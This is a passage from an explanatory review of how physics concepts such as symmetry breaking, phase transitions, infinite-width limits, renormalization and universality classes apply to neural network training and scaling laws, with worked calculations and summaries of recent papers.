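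Removing the symmetries is a better test. Training a standard image classifier can make its late-layer representations of all images in a class nearly identical, an effect called neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues saw this effect when they trained the classifier ResNet-18 on small photographs in ten classes. When they trained a version without parameter symmetries, the differences within each class persisted, so the effect depends on the symmetries, at least in this network.

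They found that in a small network trained with weight decay or noise, the rank of the representation stopped growing once the layers were wide enough, which suggests that adding units can make surprisingly little difference. They attribute this to surplus units becoming copies of one another.

They raise several objections to their own hypothesis. In most of their examples, symmetry produces the effect only together with weight decay, noise or something similar. Some of the effects also occur without symmetry, and a more basic principle, perhaps from topology, may explain both cases. Citing Anderson, they suggest that different symmetries may govern the laws at different scales. In Anderson's account, however, the states of large systems break symmetries that the underlying laws keep. Their own definition of symmetry breaking in networks follows the same pattern, since the weights lose a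 symmetry that the loss keeps.

### Signals through a hundred layers

A symmetry can also act on a network's activations. In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026) build networks whose activations are complex numbers, each with a magnitude and an angle. The inner layers are equivariant, meaning that rotating all of a layer's inputs by the same angle rotates its outputs by that angle too. The tasks do not have this symmetry, and the first and last layers are not equivariant.

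The control parameter is $\sigma_W$, which sets the size of the random starting weights. The order parameter $c$ is the average squared magnitude of the activations, measured after the nonlinear function. For small signals, each layer multiplies $c$ by $\sigma_W^2$. At $\sigma_W = 0.9$ that is a factor of 0.81 per layer, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ over a hundred layers, so every input ends up at practically zero. Zero is the only state that turning leaves unchanged, and the symmetry is unbroken. Above $\sigma_W = 1$ the signal grows until the tanh function limits it. Close to the transition it settles at

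$$c \approx \tfrac{3}{4}(\sigma_W^2 - 1)$$

which gives about 0.015 at $\sigma_W = 1.01$. The outputs now have a definite common angle. Since turning the input by some angle turns the signal by the same angle at every depth, this angle can carry information about the input through the whole network. Iqbal and colleagues compare it loosely to a Goldstone mode, a long-lived wave, such as sound in a crystal, that accompanies a broken continuous symmetry.

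They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using networks with 100 layers and 64 features. They left out the shortcuts between layers and the normalization that engineers normally need at such depths. Accuracy after five passes through the data, averaged over five runs, began to rise at $\sigma_W = 1$, where $c$ becomes non-zero. Networks with the same nonlinear function but ordinary layers trained poorly. In one set of these, $c$ also became non-zero above the transition, but accuracy improved only modestly and only near the transition. A non-zero order parameter was therefore not enough for good training, and the symmetry also mattered.

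The corner at $\sigma_W = 1$ is exact only for infinite depth. With ten layers at $\sigma_W = 0.9$, the factor is 0.12, so the signal is weaker but still there. The equation implies that the transition sharpens with depth. It assumes very wide layers, but measurements of $c$ on networks only 16 units wide agreed well with it. Iqbal and colleagues did not test whether the onset of training sharpens with width.

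They caution that their order parameter, $c$, is not the kind used in equilibrium physics, which generally measures how far parts such as spins align. No symmetry relates one unit to another in their networks, so they doubt that it is meaningful to ask whether units align. $c$ measures only the size of the activations, and they compute it before training starts. The experiment links a broken symmetry at initialization to success in training, but it does not show that training itself breaks a symmetry.

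### Small language models

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it five times for 600 epochs each. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters of text and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the Shakespeare collection. Several statistics changed together between about epochs 230 and 250, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different wrong words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply.

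Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion. They divide the generated text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The index is near 1 for independent rare events and lower for more regular ones. During training, the index for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while the index for wrong words rose toward 1. They interpret these changes as a reorganization of the model's language.

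Simple arithmetic could produce the same exchange. Suppose each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The index is $1 - p$ for correct words and $p$ for wrong ones. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for wrong words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with no change in how the words are organized. The other statistics come from the same generated text, so they are not independent confirmation.

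Hong and Hong's method of generating text may exaggerate how sudden the change was. Unless they note otherwise, the model always outputs its most probable character. If only two characters are in contention, one whose probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from never appearing to always appearing. A similar problem arises with capability jumps across model sizes. The model did learn to write words, probably over a fairly short stretch of training. But Hong and Hong trained only one size of model, so their results don't show whether the change would take up a smaller part of training in larger models, the way the window around the magnet's critical temperature narrows as $N$ grows.

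Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, look for broken symmetry in single units, which they call nodes. They use BERT-6, a language model that fills in masked words and has six transformer blocks. Each block has 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation with their own weights, and each head has 64 output nodes. The heads start with different random weights and end up recognizing different sets of tokens, although the training procedure doesn't assign tokens to heads.

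To see what part of the last block does, Rosner and colleagues train an output layer on all 768 of its attention nodes and then silence all but a few:

| Active nodes | Tokens recognized at least once | Average accuracy on these tokens | Accuracy of random guessing among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.405 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.233 | 0.123 |
| 64 (one head) | 3,507 | 0.043 | 0.0003 |
| 768 (all heads) | 23,188 | 0.365 | 0.00004 |

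With one node active, the model answers almost every masked word with one of the same three or four tokens, and only about 3 per cent of these answers are right. The range of answers is narrow partly because the other nodes are silenced, and a single number feeding a simple output layer can give only a few outputs the highest score. Rosner and colleagues calculated that limit after training the model further on one classification task with 64 labels, and found that a single node recognized about 4.5 labels, very close to the limit. But which labels a node recognizes depends on training and on its random initialization, and in that sense the symmetry among nodes is broken.

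Accuracy falls as more nodes become active, until about 12 are active, and then rises. Rosner and colleagues call this a crossover to cooperation between nodes. In the classification task, the turning point is at about six active nodes. Both crossovers occur within a single trained network as more of its nodes are switched on. Testing whether they sharpen with network size would require training networks with different numbers of nodes and comparing them.

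## Effective theories of very wide networks

Theorists can calculate what happens as a network's width, the number of units in each layer, goes to infinity, instead of training networks of many sizes. Physicists do the same with the size of a magnet. For neural networks, the calculation gives one of two answers, depending on how the starting weights and the learning rate change with width.

### Why a random wide network is Gaussian

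In an untrained network, the input to unit $i$ of the next layer is

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\phi(h_j)$$

where the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of each one. The division by $n$ keeps the width of the bell curve fixed as the layer grows. With a constant variance, $h_i$ would grow as $\sqrt{n}$.

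Now feed in two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. The same weights act on both, so the two values of $h_i$ are correlated, and together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The same holds for any finite number of inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and if its mean is zero, its covariance $K(x,x')$ describes it completely. Each layer turns one covariance into the next:

$$K^{\text{next}}(x,x') = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big]$$

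Here $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables with the previous layer's covariance. Iqbal and colleagues used the single-input version of this rule for the size of a signal through a hundred layers. For ReLU units with $\sigma^2 = 2$, two uncorrelated inputs of equal size have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The calculation doesn't require the value of any individual weight, so it is an effective theory of the untrained network.

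### Frozen features and moving features

To see what training does, take one hidden layer whose weights all start with a size of about 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n^p}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i x)$$

With $p = \tfrac12$, the size of the starting output barely depends on width. The gradient for each weight is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a network of 10,000 units a training step moves each weight by about 0.01. Each movement changes the output by about $1/n$, but all $n$ changes have the same sign and add up to a sizeable change. The network therefore learns while its hidden activations hardly change. At infinite width they don't change at all, and theorists call this limit "lazy".

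Since the weights barely change, the output depends on them almost linearly. A step on example $x'$, with error $e$, changes the output for $x$ by $-\eta\,K_{\text{NTK}}(x,x')\,e$, where

$$K_{\text{NTK}}(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much learning from one example affects the answer to another. In the lazy limit it stays constant throughout training, so the final function has an exact formula for squared error and small steps. But Simon and colleagues point out that such networks cannot adapt their features to the data, and that the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

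With $p = 1$ and a learning rate multiplied by $n$, each weight moves by an amount that does not shrink with width. The network's output starts close to zero, and the weights have to change considerably to produce any other output. Features now develop even at infinite width. Theorists describe the units as a population whose distribution changes, with each unit responding to the average of the others, much as each spin does in the mean-field magnet. They call this limit "rich". In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the corresponding rules for networks of any depth, called the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

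Finite networks show both behaviours. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a student network of 200 ReLU units is trained to match a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. They compare these outcomes to plastic and elastic deformation of a material. An engineer can thus choose which limit a network approaches, but has no such control over how the forces between iron atoms depend on the size of the bar.

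### Corrections for finite size

A finite layer can be treated as a random sample of $k$ units from an infinite one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the squared error of such a sample falls as $1/k$, so using a hundred times as many units makes the typical error ten times smaller.

Depth has the opposite effect, because each layer passes its fluctuations on to the next. The simplest case is a network of $L$ linear layers with random weights of variance $1/n$. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. Over $L$ layers the relative variance becomes

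$$\left(1 + \frac{2}{n}\right)^L - 1 \approx \frac{2L}{n}$$

| Width $n$ | Depth $L$ | $L/n$ | Typical fluctuation of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 250% |

The ratio of depth to width sets the size of the correction. Boris Hanin, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and others have studied such corrections in nonlinear networks. The calculation is different for transformers because they have shortcuts between layers. According to Simon and colleagues, the infinite-depth limit of transformers depends on whether each layer's contribution shrinks as $1/L$ or $1/\sqrt{L}$, and it is not yet clear which case matters more.

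*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose number of training examples grows in proportion to their width. The performance of these networks can differ strongly from the lazy prediction, and the paper suggests that the ratio of data to width may matter more than whether training is lazy or rich.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under μP to see how wide a network must be before the rich limit describes it. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for the loss to match that of wider networks throughout training. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the width needed was about 512, and for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text it was about 4,000. GPT-3, for comparison, has a width of 12,288. Wide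 networks also made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples and had similar attention patterns.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks performed as well as wide ones early in training but then fell behind, so the width needed to stay close to the infinite-width limit increases with training time. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not match the performance of one wide network. Averaging removes random fluctuations, so narrow networks must also have a systematic error.

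### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

The theory of wide networks has had its clearest practical success in choosing learning rates. Training a huge model dozens of times to find the best rate is impractical, and under the standard rules for scaling up a network, the best rate for a small model is wrong for a large one.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates how width affects training with a network of $n$ units that computes $f(x) = x\sum_i v_i u_i$. In the standard setup, each $u_i$ starts at a size of about 1 and each $v_i$ at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. One step of gradient descent adds $\theta u_i$ to $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to $u_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The new output contains the term $\theta\sum_i u_i^2$, which is about $\theta n$, so a network of 10,000 units overshoots a hundred times as far as one of 100. Under μP, $v_i$ starts at about $1/n$, its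 learning rate is $n$ times smaller, and the learning rate of $u_i$ is $n$ times larger. The step then changes the output by about $2\theta$ at any width.

With such rules, engineers can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* reports copying settings from a 13-million-parameter model to a 350-million-parameter one, which then beat the published results for the language model BERT-large. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. A 6.7-billion-parameter model with settings copied from a 40-million-parameter one also beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and its tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as its training.

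In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) independently tested the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters. In his standard transformers, the best of the learning rates he tried fell from 0.016 at width 128 to 0.004 at width 512 and 0.001 at width 2,048. Training the widest of these models at the narrowest one's best rate gave a loss of 7.25, compared with 2.74 at its own best rate. Under μP, the best rate stayed the same across widths in most setups, but it did not transfer reliably from the smallest model when he added trainable scale factors to the normalization layers or used the usual form of weight decay.

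It is less clear why this transfer works. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves for linear networks that the best learning rate approaches a non-zero constant as the width grows, but it might approach the constant too slowly to be useful. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, suppose that the best loss approaches its limit as $n^{-\alpha}$ and the best learning rate as $n^{-\beta}$. A small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the error's square, $n^{-2\beta}$. Tuning a small model therefore beats tuning the large one directly only if this increase shrinks faster than the gap between the best loss and its limit, which requires $\beta > \alpha/2$. In one artificial task, the best learning rate for a two-layer network under μP shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the shift would not have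 been visible in smaller experiments.

The assumptions behind μP also fail in real training. When weights are random, a gradient descent update changes the outputs about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as its size relative to the weights would suggest, because the update is aligned with the input and the weights are not. μP therefore lowers the learning rate of wide hidden layers. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor in language models and found that it soon fell from its width-dependent starting value to about 1. For most of training, weight decay kept the size of updates relative to the weights equal across widths, as long as its strength did not fall along with the learning rate. They conclude that μP mainly gives wide models a gentler start, and they could largely replace it with a longer warm-up, the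 initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard setup that already lowered every layer's learning rate as $1/n$. Nearly all the improvement came from giving a higher rate to the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. A hidden unit needs a rate that falls with $n$ because it sums over $n$ inputs, but a lookup involves no such sum. They also note that the derivation of μP assumes a fixed number of training steps as width goes to infinity, while real models train for many steps relative to their width.

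Learning rates can transfer even where the usual theory does not apply. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) finds nearly the same best rate in models from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including with one optimizer setting that violates the usual assumptions. For depth, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes the literature as divided on whether rates transfer. Infinite-width theory led engineers to a useful method, but its success is only weak evidence that language models are close to the infinite-width limit.

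### The edge of stability

Researchers found other regularities first by measurement. For example, when they train a network by gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness (the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most) typically rises and then levels off near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so near 20 for a learning rate of 0.1.

The number comes from a short calculation. For a loss of $\tfrac12 h w^2$, with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 19$, the factor is $-0.9$, so $w$ changes sign at every step and shrinks toward zero. With $h = 21$, the factor is $-1.1$, and the oscillations grow without limit.

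Real training doesn't diverge because the curvature depends on the other weights. If $h$ depends on another weight $s$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\tfrac12 h'(s)\,w^2$, so larger jumps in $w$ push $s$ harder toward lower curvature. Once the curvature drops below $2/\eta$, the jumps shrink and the curvature can rise again. Simon and colleagues cite work that turns this into an effective theory, which follows the average path and replaces the jumps with a penalty on curvature. Its predictions closely match experiments. Nobody has a full explanation of why the curvature rises in the first place.

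The law holds across quite different architectures, and Vyas and colleagues found that sharpness evolves in much the same way at different widths. But the law does not give the best learning rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) shows that, in a solvable network, the largest stable learning rate differs from the one that gives the lowest loss.

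### Learning mechanics and the Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that such results are the first parts of the mathematical theory of training they hope for, which they call learning mechanics. This theory would start from first principles and predict coarse quantities such as the loss. They do not expect it to describe everything, and compare a theory that did to a map as large as the world.

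Simon and colleagues also name an assumption that many theorists already make, the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. An engineer who computes how heat spreads through a metal rod divides the rod into short segments, and more segments give a more accurate answer to the same problem. On this view, adding units or layers to a network does the same. The hypothesis is not yet precise, but they say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be obtained in any other way.

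*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) supports the hypothesis in an idealized setting. For the networks it studies, anything learnable at infinite width is already learnable at a width bounded by some power of the number of inputs. Evidence from ordinary training is mixed. Vyas and colleagues found that wider networks did better when every training example was new, but that repeating the data could break this trend. That does not refute the hypothesis, since some other remedy for overfitting might work as well as a smaller network.

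Scaling laws are harder to explain this way. In a network of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so an error proportional to $1/n$ would fall by 68 per cent with ten times the parameters. Under Kaplan's law, the loss falls by 16 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no network can remove. But Simon and colleagues agree that a limit of infinite size with a fixed dataset does not capture the scaling laws, and they expect the right theory to let data and parameters grow together.

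### More of the same?

If the Discretization Hypothesis is right, wide networks fit Anderson's argument for new levels of description much better than his argument that larger systems behave in new ways. They have effective theories in new variables, such as a covariance or a distribution of units, that can make predictions without the individual weights. But networks of different widths become more alike as they get wider, whereas a magnet becomes less like a small one as it grows, because its magnetization stops changing sign. Doubling the width of a network already near the limit should therefore produce no surprising behavior.

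New behaviour could still appear as models grow, for at least three reasons. Developers usually increase data and training along with width, so a larger model approximates a different limit. The limit can also contain transitions, such as the one at which the hidden units of a committee machine specialize. And a network may be further from its limit than it seems, as the shift at width 8,192 shows.

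Ghosh and colleagues split each training update of a language model into the few directions that lower the loss most and all the rest. The leading directions contributed about the same at every width, while the rest contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. The leading directions mainly corresponded to easy examples and the rest to hard ones. A wider model can therefore improve on rare, difficult cases, the ones people are likely to notice, even when the total loss barely changes.

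### Can there be such a theory?

Many researchers are skeptical of efforts to build a theory of large neural networks, and Simon and colleagues answer several of their objections. Some critics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. To those who think language models are too complicated, they answer that partial theories are already useful, as with learning rates. Other critics say that the structure lies in the data, not the network. Simon and colleagues think the data and the network both need a theory, and concede that solvable models mostly use data far simpler than text. Still others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people and AI systems will make the breakthroughs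 together, and argue that human oversight of AI requires a theory that people can understand.

They give their least complete answer to the objection that none of these theories deals with meaning or skills. They add a third level, the psychology of models, to the physics of training and the biology of interpretability, and they admit that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to settle questions of meaning by itself. In the theory of wide networks, "feature learning" requires only that hidden activations change during training. An equation for the population of units might predict that some of them will form a group, and even how strongly the group will respond to a given sentence, but someone would still have to compare its responses to different sentences to discover that it responds to French.

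## Universality classes and what different architectures share

Every crystal carries sound, whatever its atoms are. Laughlin and Pines took this to show that some laws are protected from microscopic detail. Near a phase transition, this protection extends to exact numbers that very different materials share. Researchers have also claimed several kinds of universality for neural networks, and these claims can be judged against the physical case.

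### Critical exponents

Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, a magnet's magnetization is proportional to $(T_c - T)^\beta$, where $\beta$ is a critical exponent. In the mean-field model, where each spin interacts with the average of all the others, $\beta = 0.5$. Real three-dimensional magnets whose spins can point only up or down have $\beta \approx 0.33$, because their spins interact mainly with neighbours.

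Fluids have the same exponent. In a sealed vessel of carbon dioxide, liquid and vapour have different densities, and the difference, which is the order parameter here, shrinks as the vessel warms and disappears at about 31°C. In both the magnet and the fluid, the order parameter falls by a factor of about 2.1 between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent below the critical temperature, whereas mean-field theory predicts a factor of 3.2.

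Systems that share exponents in this way form a universality class, though each material still has its own critical temperature. The exponent changes if the spins lie in a flat sheet (0.125) or can point in any direction in space (about 0.37). So it depends on the dimension of the system and the symmetry of its order parameter, but not on the type of atom or the arrangement of the lattice.

### The renormalization group

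Physicists explain this by repeatedly coarse-graining a system, a method called the renormalization group. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each round into two operations. The first removes fine detail, and the second rescales what remains to make it comparable with the previous description.

Random numbers give the simplest example. Suppose we add a long list of independent random numbers in pairs and divide each sum by $\sqrt{2}$. The variance stays the same, the mean grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how far the tails differ from those of a bell curve, halves. For coin tosses of $\pm 1$, the excess kurtosis starts at $-2$, and after ten rounds, when each number combines 1,024 tosses, it is $-0.002$. In the language of the renormalization group, the mean is relevant (it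 grows), the kurtosis is irrelevant (it shrinks) and the variance is marginal (it stays the same). Lists with zero mean and the same finite variance all approach the same bell curve, which is a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged. This is why wide random networks are Gaussian whatever the distribution of their weights.

The fixed point for a three-dimensional magnet is much harder to find, but the reasoning is similar. Merge each cube of $b \times b \times b$ spins into one. Near the fixed point, the distance $t$ from the critical temperature grows by a factor of $b^{1.59}$ and an external magnetic field by $b^{2.48}$, and all other differences between up-down magnets shrink. The magnetization measures how the energy per spin (strictly, the free energy) responds to the field. Merging multiplies that energy by $b^3$, because each new spin stands for $b^3$ old ones. Together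 these factors give

$$m(t) = b^{2.48-3}\, m(b^{1.59}\,t)$$

Choosing $b$ so that $b^{1.59}|t| = 1$ gives $m \propto |t|^{0.52/1.59} = |t|^{0.33}$. The calculation does not use any property of a particular atom.

Systems therefore belong to the same universality class only if their exponents agree numerically, and ideally a coarse-graining also shows which details stop mattering and why. Such a coarse-graining is difficult to construct for neural networks. In a magnet, the natural scale is distance, and parts interact mostly with what is near them. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidate scales for networks, such as the length of a stretch of text or the noise level in an image generator, but do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. They treat width and dataset size as control parameters, not as directions in which to coarse-grain.

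### Activation functions before training

The claim that comes closest to the physical standard concerns untrained networks of very great width, in which depth can serve as the scale. Let $K$ be the variance of the inputs to a layer's units. Take an activation function that behaves near zero as $\phi(x) = x - cx^3$, with positive $c$, and random weights at the critical size where small signals neither grow nor shrink. Each layer then turns $K$ into approximately $K - 6cK^2$, so $1/K$ grows by about $6c$ per layer, and after $\ell$ layers

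$$K \approx \frac{1}{6c\,\ell}$$

After 100 layers, the signal is about 0.005 for tanh, where $c = \tfrac13$, and about 0.01 for a sine function, where $c = \tfrac16$. In both cases the signal decays with depth with exponent $-1$, and the function's higher-order terms affect only small corrections. With ReLU units at their own critical weight size, the signal keeps its strength at any depth, because the function has a kink at zero and looks the same at every magnification.

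Roberts and Yaida, working with Hanin, call such groups universality classes. The name is fair because the exponents agree within each group, and a short calculation shows which property of the activation function matters. But the result describes random, untrained networks.

### Do scaling laws share their exponents?

Scaling laws hold for many architectures, which on its own shows only that the curves have the same form. To compare exponents, one has to fit them in the same way. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, use

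$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no network can remove. For one family of language models, leaving out $E$ nearly halved the exponent. Kaplan's formula has no $E$ and an exponent of 0.076. Barkeshli and his coauthors refitted the data from a later study by DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, with $E$ included and got 0.35.

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. To test this, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks. A walker moves among 8,192 points along about 53,000 random links, and the network predicts the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one. They then made the data more like language in steps, training on sequences generated from a table of how often one token follows another, then on sequences generated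 by small transformers trained on text, and finally on real text. All the exponents below come from networks trained under μP.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, about 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walks, about 8,000 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
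| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The parameter exponent is roughly half as large for real text as for token pairs. Unlike a magnet's critical exponent, which doesn't depend on the magnet's size, it also differs between two random graphs that differ only in size, although the individual fits scatter by about 0.13.

The learning method seems to matter too. A program that counts the walker's steps would have an excess loss proportional to $1/D$ after $D$ observed steps, an exponent of 1, and the transformers had lower exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues also found a parameter exponent of about 0.5 for real text under μP but 0.35 under the standard setup. If that holds up, ten times as many parameters would remove 68 per cent of the removable loss under μP and 55 per cent under the standard setup. They call the evidence preliminary, and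 the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size. Results for two-layer and four-layer networks agreed.

Simon and colleagues cite this work when they write that exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimizer. They also cite a 2026 paper by Yizhou Liu and colleagues, *Universal one-third time scaling in learning peaked distributions*, whose title claims a universal exponent for training time. Some dependence on architecture would be compatible with universality, since a magnet's exponents also depend on its dimension. But a magnet's exponents change from one fixed value to another when the dimension changes, and most other changes don't affect them. The parameter exponents in the table are different for almost every dataset, so for now scaling laws have a common form but can't be grouped into one universality class.

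### A renormalization group for networks

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, offer a reason why exponents might drift like this. They start from an infinitely wide network in the lazy limit, trained with noise and weight decay until its outputs settle into a stable distribution. The function it computes splits into modes, numbered from the easiest to learn to the hardest. The network's kernel gives mode $k$ a strength $\lambda_k$ that falls as $k^{-(1+a)}$, and the square of the target's component in that mode falls as $k^{-(1+b)}$. With $P$ training examples and a noise level $\kappa$, the network learns a fraction

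$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P}$$

of mode $k$. For $\lambda_k = k^{-1.2}$ and $P/\kappa = 1{,}000$, it learns 98 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 316 and less than 2 per cent of mode 10,000.

The coarse-graining averages over the weakest modes, which the network has not learned, much as a physicist averages over the smallest-scale fluctuations in a magnet. The rescaling then stretches the numbering of the remaining modes to fill the original range.

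In the lazy limit the modes don't affect one another. A finite width or a different loss function makes them interact, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent by adding the square of the total squared error, multiplied by a coupling strength. The interaction is relevant if it grows as they remove modes. In a magnet, such a term grows as a single power of the rescaling factor, called its scaling dimension. Here no single power applies, because any mode can interact with any other, however far apart their numbers are, and the modes are discrete. Some contributions are therefore smaller than others by one factor of the rescaling, and the theory gives the interaction a scaling interval from $2b - 1$ to $2b$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.2$, the interval is 1.4 to 2.4, so the interaction's effect grows by a factor between 2.6 and 5.3 each time the number of modes halves. The interaction is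 relevant because the whole interval is above zero.

How far the interactions can grow depends on the amount of data. Coarse-graining stops at the last mode the network can learn. With more data, that mode is further up the list, so coarse-graining removes fewer modes. Two networks with different interactions therefore become more alike as their datasets grow, and both approach the infinite-width theory, which has no interactions.

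This is universality in the physicist's sense, with an explicit coarse-graining and a fixed point. However, the exponents depend on $a$ and $b$. One part of the loss falls as $P^{-a/(1+a)}$, which gives an exponent of 0.17 for $a = 0.2$ and 0.33 for $a = 0.5$. The data and the kernel, and hence the architecture, together determine these numbers, which can take any value in a range. Networks would then fall into a continuum of classes rather than a few distinct ones. The theory also lacks the usual version of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which gives three-dimensional magnets an exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.5.

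Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the theory in simulations of their model. When they used the theory to adjust the noise and the interaction for a system with 500 training examples, its errors in each mode matched those of a system with 1,000. The calculation assumes strong regularization, which makes training and test error indistinguishable in it. They leave the comparison with real networks to future work and warn that the corrections fade slowly enough to matter at any realistic amount of data.

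### Training curves that collapse

When physicists measure magnets of several sizes near the critical temperature and rescale the axes correctly, the curves fall on top of one another. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found something similar in training loss curves. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict small images piece by piece or the next move in a chess game, training each model for the length of time that makes the best use of its compute. They then subtracted the irreducible loss $L_0$ and rescaled each curve so that both compute and loss equal 1 at the end of training.

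The rescaled curves were almost identical. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the curves for different model sizes differed less than the curves for a single model trained with different random seeds. This is possible because dividing each run's loss by its final value cancels some of the run's noise.

Much of the collapse follows from the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss after $t$ tokens for a model with $p$ parameters is, in suitable units,

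$$L = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$$

Compute is proportional to $t$ times $p$. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of compute requires $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu p^{-\nu}$, so the two terms keep a constant ratio as models grow. With $r = \nu/\mu$, the rescaled loss at a fraction $x$ of training is

$$\frac{r x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}$$

and the model size has dropped out. If both exponents are 0.5, for instance, every model has 1.5 times its final removable loss when it is a quarter of the way through. This formula fits runs with a constant learning rate. For other schedules the curves are not simple power laws, and Qiu and colleagues explain their collapse with a model of the noise in training.

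The collapse is a sensitive test of whether engineers have scaled a model well. For the chess models, the best training length grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. Changing the exponent to 1.2 made the final losses only slightly worse but clearly separated the curves. In another type of network, replacing μP with one learning rate for all widths broke the collapse even among small models whose final losses were practically equal. The results also support the view that the right large-system limit lets model size and training time grow together, whereas the usual infinite-width limit keeps training time fixed.

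"Universal" has a narrower meaning here than in physics, where a magnet and a fluid share one rescaled curve. Models of different sizes share a curve within one setup, but each learning-rate schedule has its own curve, and the formula implies that tasks with different exponents also have different curves.

### Representations that grow alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They tested it by checking whether a language model represents two captions as similar when an image model represents the matching pictures as similar.

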